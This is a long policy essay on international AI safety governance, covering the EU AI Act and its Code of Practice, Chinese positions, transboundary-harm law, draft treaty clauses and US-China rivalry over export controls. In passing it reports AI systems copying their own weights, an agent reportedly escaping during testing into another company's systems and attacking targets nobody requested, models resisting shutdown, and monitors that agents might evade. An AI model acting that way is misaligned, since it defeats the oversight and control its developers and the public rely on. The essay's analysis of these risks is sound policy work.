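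If a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage, the developer must file an initial report within five days of learning that the model was involved. The deadline is two days if a model's involvement leads to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The security rules also treat AI models as possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled staff and industrial spies.

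Several of the Code's provisions let people outside the company's management learn about problems and discuss them. Independent evaluators should normally get access to the version of a released model with the fewest safeguards. A company may not ordinarily delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days or retaliate against them for testing in good faith. The Code also treats whistleblower protection as a sign of a healthy safety culture. These provisions most clearly embody the rights-first idea of control, and they would be the hardest to reproduce in a country without a free press.

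The main weakness is that each developer chooses its own tiers and is the first to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Office can now challenge that judgement. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). These powers are a few months old, so it is too early to judge how well they work against a company that insists its model is safe.

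The Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. This might look like interference in how the United States or China governs its laboratories, but China would struggle to object because, under its own 2023 initiative, anyone who supplies AI products to another country should obey that country's laws. The EU could cite this clause when it asks to test a Chinese model on sale in Europe. By the same reasoning, the EU has no say over a model that a Chinese company keeps in China.

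### National security stays at home

Rights-first states have also kept their most sensitive uses of AI out of these rules. The Council of Europe's convention lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. According to the proposal text on EU Monitor, the AI Act likewise excludes systems used exclusively for national security, which is the "sole responsibility" of each member state. EU members are thus unwilling to let even the EU supervise these uses.

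Even the Code makes an exception for national security. A developer must send the AI Office its safety report without any redactions except those that national security laws require. An American company could therefore have to withhold from European regulators whatever American security law forbids it to share, possibly including the most important test results.

Civil society groups have sharply criticised these exemptions. Francesca Fanucci of ECNL told SecurityWeek that the convention's principles were "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raised serious questions about whether anyone could enforce them. SecurityWeek adds that in times of tension a government can call almost anything a matter of national security. Xi's complaint about "overstretching the national security concept" is similar, though he was objecting to restrictions on trade and the campaigners to surveillance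 without safeguards. A government could plausibly apply the national security label to an entire frontier laboratory.

In the rights-first states' defence, the convention still requires activities exempted for national security to be consistent with international human rights law. Under the explanatory report, the convention also covers ordinary police work and the non-security uses of systems that also serve national security. People in these European states can also turn to the European Court of Human Rights, while Chinese citizens have no comparable international court. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy.

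Still, the exemptions weaken any claim that rights-first states accept outside scrutiny where it is most uncomfortable. WAICO and the BRICS guidelines also exclude military AI, so both sides leave a gap. This makes a shared agenda easier to agree on but less valuable. Each side already accepts that the other will exempt its armed forces and intelligence agencies, so a first agreement would probably cover civilian frontier models and leave out some of the most dangerous uses.

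### Which clauses could a government misuse?

Whether a safety agreement without rights commitments would do harm depends on its clauses. The Code's measures are useful test cases because many of them could be included in an international agreement, and one can imagine each being applied in a country without independent courts.

Some of the Code's measures could easily serve a censor. The Code suggests that developers monitor and filter a model's inputs and outputs. In Europe, such a filter might catch someone who instructs an agent to copy itself to other computers. In an authoritarian state, the same filter could catch questions about a banned protest, and the authorities could call both requests unsafe. Training a model to refuse certain requests and restricting access to approved users raise the same problem. The Code also mentions watching public forums and social media for patterns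 of use, and analysing logs with privacy-preserving techniques, without which the analysis would amount to surveillance.

China has proposed a common way to identify AI agents. This could help trace a runaway agent, but if the identifier also named the person running the agent, it would give the police a record of what that person did online.

Other clauses offer a censor very little because they apply to models and the companies that build them. A promise to halt development of a model that people cannot reliably shut down gives no one a reason to read citizens' messages, and neither does a duty to report that a model has copied its own weights or to test whether it resists correction. A determined government could still abuse these clauses, for example by ordering a halt at a company whose owner had fallen from favour, or by using rules on insider threats to spy on researchers. But the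 abuse would affect a small number of firms and their staff, not the general public.

What a government can already do also matters. China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, so it needs no international agreement to censor a chatbot. An agreement is more likely to do harm by making such censorship respectable or by spreading the tools for it. A poorer government that cannot yet filter AI conversations might receive the equipment as safety assistance. Rights groups similarly feared that the UN convention on cybercrime would help repressive governments obtain data on their critics.

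The rights-first warning is therefore right about an agreement that regulates what people ask AI to do, but much weaker against one that regulates what developers build. Negotiators could reduce the remaining risk by limiting the text to how models behave and what developers must do. They could also borrow Article 21 of the Council of Europe's convention, under which nothing in the treaty limits existing human rights. With such a clause, a government could still abuse its citizens, but it could not use the excuse that the agreement required it to.

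### The arms-control reply

Supporters of a narrower agreement can answer that democracies have long made arms-control treaties with governments that abuse rights. In 1963 the United States and Britain agreed with the Soviet Union to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles and to allow inspectors on each other's territory. The Soviet Union locked up dissidents throughout this period, and neither treaty required it to stop. People living under a repressive government also have as much to lose as anyone else from a nuclear war or an AI system that nobody can stop. On this view, refusing to negotiate would leave them exposed to these dangers without ending the repression.

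The comparison with arms control works well for promises about models, such as a promise not to deploy one that resists shutdown, but less well for the monitoring of users. A badly drafted AI agreement might give a government a new way to read its citizens' private messages, which a treaty limiting missiles does not.

Security talks with Moscow sometimes included human rights. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the Soviet Union, accepted both non-intervention in internal affairs and respect for human rights as principles. The Act was not legally binding, and Soviet authorities imprisoned several people who tried to monitor compliance with it. But it gave dissidents a text that their government had signed and could not easily call foreign propaganda.

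China might accept a general sentence on rights in an AI agreement, since its 2023 initiative already lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values. It would be far more likely to resist a clause that let another government raise a particular case. Rights-first states would then have to decide whether a general sentence was enough, and those with the stricter position would probably say no.

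## The case for a narrow agreement without shared values

A rights-first state that takes the modest position could sign a safety agreement with a government whose treatment of its own people it condemns. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. An AI system beyond control would harm states whatever their political system.
2. Non-interference protects a state's choices about its own affairs, but not activities that gravely harm other states.
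3. A duty to prevent such harm from one's own territory is therefore compatible with non-interference.
4. Rights-first states can accept this duty without endorsing the other side's domestic order.

If all four hold, governments can work together against loss of control while disagreeing about almost everything else.

### A danger to every political system

Arms control has mostly dealt with states that threaten one another. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, points out that AI adds a different kind of danger, because a powerful misaligned system could do grievous harm to humanity in general. Sullivan was President Joe Biden's national security adviser and worked to keep the American lead in AI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate what Washington and Beijing have in common. A government may gain from pointing a missile at a rival, but not from an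 AI system that ignores its own operators.

A small accident of roughly this kind has already happened. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People eventually contained it with the help of an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This was far from a full loss of control, since people regained it, but the failure spread from one company to another, and a rival country's technology helped to stop it.

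The premise is strongest for the most extreme scenarios, which are also the ones experts dispute most. A smaller accident might damage only the country where it began, and other governments would have little reason to care.

A shared danger doesn't guarantee that governments will be careful. Suppose a government believes that skipping some tests would raise the chance of a worldwide accident from 1 percent to 2 percent, but would put it well ahead of its rivals. It would keep the whole benefit of the lead but share the extra danger with every other country. Its rivals could reason the same way, and all of them might then run risks that each would prefer nobody to run, so they have a good reason to negotiate.

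Passive loss of control mainly harms a government's own citizens, so it fits the premise badly and a narrow agreement would have to leave it out.

### The limits of sovereignty in law

Sovereignty has long included duties to other states. In the *Island of Palmas* case of 1928, a territorial dispute between the United States and the Netherlands, the tribunal held that a state's authority over its territory brings an obligation to protect other states' rights there. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) starts from this case and two later ones to work out what care states must take with AI.

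In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged land in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to take the matter to a tribunal, which ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter. The ruling, as quoted by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, sets two conditions: the case must be "of serious consequence" and there must be "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. A catastrophic AI accident would easily meet the first condition, but the second is a problem for anyone who wants to act before an accident happens.

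In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. It held that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

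The same judgment also limits what a victim may do. After the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence, and the Court found that this violated Albanian sovereignty. Similarly, a state that feared an accident in a foreign AI laboratory could demand that the other government take care, but could not send its own people in to inspect it.

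The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) sets out a more general duty. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. Under its articles, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other states, or at least to minimise the risk, even if they do not share a border. The articles cover activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", and many researchers see loss of control in roughly those terms. A government that underestimated the danger is not excused, because the test is what a properly informed observer would have known.

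This is a duty of due diligence, so the law judges a state by its efforts, not by whether it succeeds. The Commission gives the example of a 1986 accident in which the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately. By analogy, a government might be at fault if it let a private AI company run dangerous experiments without supervision.

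Due diligence allows for differences between countries, within limits. Coco and Dias explain that a state must act reasonably according to its capacity, but must also acquire the minimum machinery of government that the task requires. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over ships built in Britain for the Confederacy in the American Civil War, Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The tribunal objected that a state must amend its laws if they are insufficient. China says that each country should govern AI in ways that suit its national conditions, but on this reasoning, those conditions would not excuse a country for having no rules at all on frontier laboratories.

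Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly took note of the articles. States have not since negotiated a treaty based on them. But the duty to prevent environmental harm across borders is part of customary law, so it binds states even without a treaty.

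### How far the law reaches software

The Commission limited its articles to harm from the "physical consequences" of an activity, mainly to keep out disputes about monetary and economic policy. The harm must follow from the nature of the activity, not from a later policy decision. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles may cover the risk of an accidental explosion, but they do not cover a government's decision to fire the weapons.

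Loss of control is more like the accidental explosion than the decision to fire, since in its active form a system can escape without anyone having decided that it should. It is less clear that software has physical consequences in the Commission's sense. If an escaped agent shut down a foreign power grid and hospital patients died, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the consequences were physical. If the agent wiped a foreign bank's records, the harm would be serious but hard to call physical, and the articles would probably not apply.

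Coco and Dias argue that the customary duty is wider than the articles. They cite state practice on lost revenue, the cost of relocating people and even anxiety about nuclear damage. They also quote an earlier special rapporteur, who said the subject was never meant to be limited to ecology. These examples show that the duty can extend beyond physical harm, but they are rather weak support for applying it to AI.

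The rule in *Corfu Channel* requires that the state knew, or should have known, about an act contrary to another state's rights, but it does not require physical harm. Coco and Dias suggest that a state should expect AI to fail in situations it was not trained for. That standard seems too broad, because under it almost every government would have known about almost every AI failure in advance.

Other legal work is similarly cautious. According to Just Security, a law and policy forum, international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care on states over AI agents developed or deployed on their territory. The Institut de Droit International (2025) restated the duties of prevention and due diligence, but for the environment beyond national borders rather than AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that the law on who should pay for cross-border AI harm is also underdeveloped.

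Timing is also a problem because, according to Coco and Dias, a state breaches these general duties only once harm has occurred. That is tolerable for a smelter, whose operator can pay for the damage and install better equipment, but it is little use if people cannot regain control of an AI system. Existing law therefore provides a well-established principle for a shared agenda, but governments would still need a new agreement on what a laboratory must do before harm occurs.

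### Prevention without a veto

A treaty containing such a duty would not breach the legal rule of non-interference, since each state would join by consent. The Commission's articles also let potential victims take part in managing the risk but give them no right to veto the activity. *Global AI governance essential in a divided world* (Kettemann, 2026) describes cooperation as "an exercise of sovereignty, not its antithesis" and counts loss of human control among the risks that states share. Kettemann is a law professor at the University of Innsbruck, but the article appeared in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, which is slight evidence that the idea is acceptable in Beijing.

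A sovereignty-first government might reply that the duty would give powerful states a new excuse. Washington, for example, could declare Chinese laboratories careless to justify more export controls. The duty would neither authorise nor prevent such controls, and Beijing already suspects American motives. But the duty could also help weaker states such as Kenya by giving them a legal basis for asking Washington and Beijing what they were doing to prevent an accident.

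Such questions might still count as interference in the broad sense diplomats use. The premise is therefore legally sound, but its political value depends on how much each government is willing to explain and whether others can check its answers.

### The same duty from the right to life

Rights-first states can derive much the same duty from their own principles. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the duty to protect life requires states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. The threat need not come from a person, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster. The threat may also cross a border, as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held about environmental damage.

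The hardest step is to show that the duty covers a danger that may never materialise. Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead but found no violation of the right to life. They also acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precise scope of the precautionary principle. Another difficulty is that China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, though Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is customary law and binds every state.

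But China does not need to accept this reasoning. A European government could support the duty because every person has a right to life, and the Chinese government could support it because every state has a right not to be harmed by its neighbours. The European government would not have to approve of Chinese censorship, just as *Trail Smelter* did not require Canada to approve of American domestic policy.

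The phrase "all appropriate measures" lets each government choose its own measures, and a repressive one could choose surveillance. Rights-first states would therefore still want the text limited to developers and models. Those who take the stricter position would reject even that text, and the law on cross-border harm cannot settle that political disagreement.

### Agreement without shared reasons

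The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for when people with different religions or moral outlooks accept the same principles of justice for different reasons. A Catholic and an atheist might both support freedom of conscience, the Catholic because they believe forced faith is worthless and the atheist because they believe nobody can be sure which faith is true. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only as long as the balance of power makes it worthwhile. An overlapping consensus is more stable because each side would keep to it even if that side became more powerful.

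An AI agreement could be what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, which each side supports for its own reasons, or a modus vivendi, which lasts only while the balance of power holds. If Chinese leaders believe that a runaway system would endanger China, they have a reason to keep their promise whoever is ahead. If one side signs only to slow the other down, it will probably leave when that stops working. Rawls drew this distinction for citizens of a single democratic society, though, and rival states have no common courts or elections to hold them together.

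The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less demanding sort of agreement, which he called "incompletely theorized", in which people settle a particular question and leave the deeper one open. For example, two judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment may still agree that ten years is too long for stealing a bicycle. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known case. Its drafters came from several philosophical and religious traditions and agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on why people have them.

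Sunstein also noticed the reverse, in which people agree on an abstract principle but not on what it requires. "AI must remain under human control" is such a principle. A promise not to deploy a model that resists shutdown is specific enough that governments can keep it without agreeing on why control matters.

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements to AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about existing harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with those who worry about much more powerful future systems. They thought such agreements suit disagreements that are unlikely to be resolved soon, on matters that need action now. The disagreement between China and Europe arguably meets both conditions, although they are armed rivals rather than colleagues in the same field.

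Stix and Maas also warned that these agreements can be brittle. Since the parties have never worked out where their agreement ends, it may break down when a new question comes up. They worried most about agreements on vague principles, which hide differences without leading to action. They advised staying close to concrete measures. This matters even more between governments willing to exploit a vague phrase.

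### One clause, drafted three ways

The following clauses are an illustration, and no government has proposed them. All three are meant to prevent loss of control. A sovereignty-first government might begin with this:

> Each State shall ensure, in accordance with its laws and national conditions, that AI developed in its territory is always under human control. No State shall use AI safety as a pretext to interfere in the internal affairs of others or to restrict their access to technology.

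A rights-first government would strike out "national conditions", which could excuse almost anything. It would also strike out the second sentence, which could rule out criticism as well as export controls. And it would want a different phrase from "under human control", since a chatbot that a ministry censors is under human control too. Its own draft might look like this:

> Each State shall protect the right to life against AI systems that escape human control. It shall establish independent oversight, protect whistleblowers and provide an effective remedy to everyone affected. Any State may raise another State's failure to do so.

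China would probably strike out everything after the first sentence. Independent oversight and protection for whistleblowers would affect how the party supervises companies, and the last sentence invites exactly the sort of comment that Chinese officials call interference. A neutral version could borrow from the law on cross-border harm:

> Each State shall take all appropriate measures to ensure that developers in its territory do not train, test or deploy an AI system that could cause significant harm in another State and that they cannot reliably correct or shut down. A State that learns of such a system shall without delay inform the States likely to be affected. This clause does not limit existing obligations, including those on human rights, or give any State a right to inspect another's territory without that State's consent.

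The standard in this version is whether developers can correct the system and shut it down, which engineers can at least try to test. Leaving out the word "control" avoids the several meanings of the Chinese term "controllability". "All appropriate measures" and "significant harm" come from the International Law Commission's articles.

Both sides would still want changes to the clause. China might delete "including on human rights" and soften "without delay" to "as appropriate". It would also complain that the clause contains nothing on access to technology. A rights-first government would most likely want to remove "in another State", because these words leave a country's own citizens unprotected. But they also make the clause compatible with non-interference. Without them, the clause would cover how a government protects its own people, which sovereignty-first states would regard as an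 internal matter. Rights-first states would have to accept this limit and seek protection for those citizens through other treaties.

### Proposals for Washington and Beijing

Some specialists think the United States and China should start with something less formal than a clause. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer because its national security required it, regardless of what the other did. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, doubts that binding agreements with real force are possible at present.

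The two sides could still exchange warnings about new threats and ways to test whether a model can, for example, deliberately evade a human operator. Sheehan recognises that a good test may also help someone build the ability it tests for, so he would share only what clearly favours safety. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it.

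Sheehan does not expect the governments to trust each other. He thinks officials can tell from a serious conversation whether their counterparts have understood a risk, even if not whether they will act on it. Without such conversations, each side will assume the other is sacrificing safety to win the race. He also thinks Americans can learn from how China registers and tests models, although he rejects much of that system's purpose.

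The weakness of the approach is that it relies on self-interest, which can also lead states to rush. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel might not be enough.

Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, proposes a fuller agenda for the official talks, based on the three categories of risk in Bengio and colleagues' scientific review. On misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, the governments could draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. On malfunctions, they could work towards common evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release and incident reporting, with a joint technical group that meets regularly. On systemic risks, they could discuss children, jobs and education. Xiao also suggests emergency contact points between the relevant agencies.

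Xiao considers misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and systemic risks perhaps the least politically sensitive. Loss of control belongs under malfunctions, which Xiao does not put first. This order is sensible diplomacy, but the two governments could spend years on fraud and child protection without addressing systems that escape control.

Xiao and Sheehan also differ over export controls. Xiao wants both sides to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Sheehan insists that the United States should not loosen its chip controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety, because a government that adopts safety measures only as a concession will carry them out badly. The positions are compatible in principle, since pausing new restrictions would not loosen existing ones, but Beijing may well see any restrictions as a reason to doubt that Washington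 wants to cooperate.

Rivals can work together more safely on some technical subjects than on others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four areas of research for the risk that joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage.

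| Area | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about sensitive hardware; one side hides a backdoor |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | States shape the standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | Someone misuses the cluster or tampers with it |
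| Evaluations | Joint tests for dangerous abilities | Testing methods help a rival to improve its models or reveal security secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification research and protocols to be the less challenging areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly consist of common knowledge, so there is little to steal. They also note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The United States could want to prevent accidental Soviet detonations without approving of the Soviet system. The study compares the risks of each kind of cooperation but does not estimate the benefits.

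Sheehan and Xiao both want the two countries to discuss evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues consider this one of the harder areas for cooperation because methods for testing a model can also improve it. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helps evaluators find out what it can do, but it also makes many models better at their tasks. Sheehan suggests discussing general approaches to testing if the details are too sensitive.

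Another option, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest, is to evaluate the systems that monitor and control a model instead of the model itself. American and Chinese engineers could compare how reliably their monitors catch an agent that tries to copy itself, without revealing how capable their best agents are. They would have to be careful with the results, since a list of what a monitor misses would also help anyone trying to evade it.

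## The case that safety talk serves rivalry

Even a narrow agreement on loss of control requires each government to believe that the other is worried about AI systems and is not just trying to get ahead. Sceptics in the West and in China accuse the other side of using safety talk to win markets, influence or time, and each group has some evidence.

### Western doubts about Beijing

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that a country that writes the rules for AI helps its own companies. If developing countries adopt Chinese standards along with cheap Chinese models, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell there, while American companies will face higher costs and political dilemmas.

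They also argue that Chinese authorities have so far viewed model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". A think tank under China's industry ministry, for example, published a safety benchmark that covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and historical issues. A chatbot could presumably lose marks for an accurate answer about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, although such an answer has no bearing on whether people can shut the chatbot down. Wong and Fedasiuk cite an essay, "AI coordination without illusion", for the view that China's engagement has been "more performative than substantive". Even so, they think Beijing will gain diplomatically from that engagement.

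An older version of the charge is that China wants technology more than restraint. The Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future*, from 2024, draws a parallel with the 1990s, when President Jiang Zemin courted American internet companies while speaking at home of absorbing foreign technology and becoming self-reliant. The party later used the internet for censorship and surveillance. The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, are consistent with this charge. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls.

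All this shows fairly convincingly that Beijing wants influence and chips, which it makes little effort to hide. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing has no real concern about loss of control, because a government can both censor chatbots and fear runaway agents. Wong and Fedasiuk still want Washington to take part in multilateral talks on AI, so that China does not shape the results alone.

### Chinese doubts about Silicon Valley

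The Chinese charge became much louder in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each frontier company, then coordinating the pace among companies in democracies, and finally seeking to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

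Amodei also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures "would slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". His Chinese critics can use this prediction to argue that his safety proposals serve American rivalry with China.

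An editorial in the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development", so even this attack treated the danger as real. China's commerce ministry saw "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry was treating a company head's personal blog post as if it were White House policy.

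Four days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (2026) compared the executives' words with their conduct. It noted that Amodei published his essay the day after news broke of Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. OpenAI, whose chief executive Sam Altman endorsed the slowdown, had released a new flagship model earlier that month. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told the newspaper that compulsory tests and audits would slow newcomers more than the leaders, who can afford them.

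Some Americans share these suspicions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should police itself. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", in which an industry obtains rules that protect it from competitors.

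The companies' conduct is weaker evidence than it appears. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, so a company that keeps buying computing power is not necessarily contradicting him. The idea of pacing also predates the share sale. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government in July to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Many of them presumably own shares too, but they were asking for limits on their own work.

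American politicians have also mostly used rivalry with China as a reason to reject safety rules. President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down, saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen that centres its case against safety regulation on the Chinese threat. If safety talk mainly served American power, one would expect the people in charge of that power to support it more.

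In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts say that the executives who want to slow down and the officials who refuse are both trying to contain China. But if both positions count as evidence of containment, it is hard to see what an American could say that would count against it. By contrast, a British commentary is titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026).

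Beijing also has a more direct reason for distrust. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a June 2026 report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. To a Chinese security official, an advanced American model may be most dangerous when it does what its operators want. An official who thinks this way will probably give less attention to a warning that the model might later escape their control.

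### Defining the danger as a form of power

An associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy makes a more general version of the argument in an essay for China Daily, which the Philippine Daily Inquirer republished. The Inquirer version, *AI's greatest risk*, describes experts who agree at one conference after another that AI threatens everyone, then go home and compete. Its explanation is that "defining AI risk has itself become a new arena for international competition".

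On this account, each power emphasises the AI danger that suits its strengths, because nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction which risk is the greatest, whereas anyone can measure the blast and fallout of a nuclear weapon. Americans talk about existential risk from frontier models, which presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europeans talk about trustworthy AI, which lets them apply to AI the regulatory expertise they gained from data protection. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Each power would gain an advantage if the others accepted its definition as scientific consensus.

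The argument is even-handed, and it explains why governments can argue for months over a phrase. It also explains why a government emphasises a danger, but it does not show whether the danger exists. The essay recommends giving up on a single framework and letting different governance models prove themselves in practice. That could work for rules on hiring software, whose effects stay mostly in one country. It is less suitable for an AI agent that can copy itself across borders, because the least careful country's experiment could harm all the others.

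### Who gains from a pause

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that those in front "want everyone else to slow down" once their lead becomes harder to keep. A leader may therefore propose a slowdown out of fear of AI or out of fear of losing.

Suppose that American laboratories are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and that Washington proposes a one-year pause. The effect on the race depends on the design:

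- Under a freeze, nobody may train a more capable model than they already have. After a year the Americans are still six months ahead, and they have sold the better product throughout.
- Under a ceiling, nobody may go beyond the best existing American model, but anyone below that level may continue. Chinese laboratories catch up after about six months, and the lead disappears.
- Under a slowdown with chip controls, American laboratories slow down somewhat and Chinese laboratories, short of chips, slow down more. The lead grows.

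The freeze and the ceiling both keep the world from building anything more capable than today's best model. They differ mainly in who keeps the lead, so Washington's choice between them would be better evidence of its motives than the call for a pause. The test is still imperfect, because a freeze also limits how many laboratories have a model at the most dangerous level, and a government sincerely concerned about safety could reasonably want that.

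Now suppose Chinese laboratories were six months ahead and Beijing proposed the freeze at the UN, citing Xi's call to keep AI under human control. American officials would probably say that China wanted to make its lead permanent, and they could use Ma's argument unchanged. Refusing would not show that they were indifferent to loss of control, and the same is true of a Chinese refusal today.

China is behind in AI, and its calls to share technology and stop "overstretching the national security concept" would help it catch up, as well as helping poorer countries make AI safer. Western sceptics notice the benefit to China, much as Chinese sceptics notice that a freeze would benefit the side that is ahead.

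Such proposals change few minds, as a simple probability example shows. Suppose Beijing puts the chance that Washington mainly wants safety at 30 percent. Either sort of American government would readily propose a freeze that preserved its lead, so Beijing's estimate stays at 30 percent after such a proposal. Now suppose a safety-minded government would offer the ceiling 80 percent of the time and a purely competitive one only 10 percent of the time. If Washington offers it, Beijing's estimate should rise to about 77 percent (0.24 divided by 0.31). These numbers are invented, but in general an offer is informative only if an insincere government would be unlikely to make it.

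### Export controls and Pax Silica

American chip controls are the clearest case of a policy that can be justified by either caution or rivalry. The United States barred the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China in 2019, according to Asia Times (2026). It banned exports of high-end Nvidia chips to China from October 2022 and extended the restrictions on machines a year later. But *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recounts that in 2025 Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China after restricting it. That December, Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200 to approved customers. These reversals make it harder to present the controls as a safety measure, because nobody had shown that AI had become less dangerous.

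In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains that the new rule closes a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips are likely to reach China, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, together with an end to H200 sales, would leave the United States with 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of 6.

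Someone who sincerely fears loss of control can want the United States to keep its lead over China. Rhodium Group reasons that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. Anthropic has argued that a large American lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. But someone who only wants the United States to win would support the same export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, made a competitive argument, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

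Restrictions on the models themselves have added to the distrust. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. In The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026), Jacob Helberg says that the brief curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe. They may have done so, but an order that shut out French researchers along with Chinese ones is unlikely to have reassured Europe either.

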